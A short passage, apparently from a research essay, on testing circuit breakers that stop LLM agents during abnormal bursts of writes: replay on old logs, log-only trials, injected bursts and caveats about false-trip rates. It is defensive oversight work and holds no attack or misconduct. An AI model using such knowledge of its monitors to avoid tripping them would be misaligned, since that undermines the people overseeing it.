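No one appears to have published a test of a breaker that detects abnormal bursts of writes by agents in everyday use. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulated breaker responded to recorded losses rather than unusual activity. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents while they work, but does so to detect failing tasks.

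A company can test a breaker the way it would test a new policy, first on old logs and then in log-only mode on live traffic. It can add artificial bursts to the old logs to measure how many writes would get through before the breaker trips. A few weeks without a false trip are only weak evidence that false trips are rare. If there are none in 30 days, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one every ten days.
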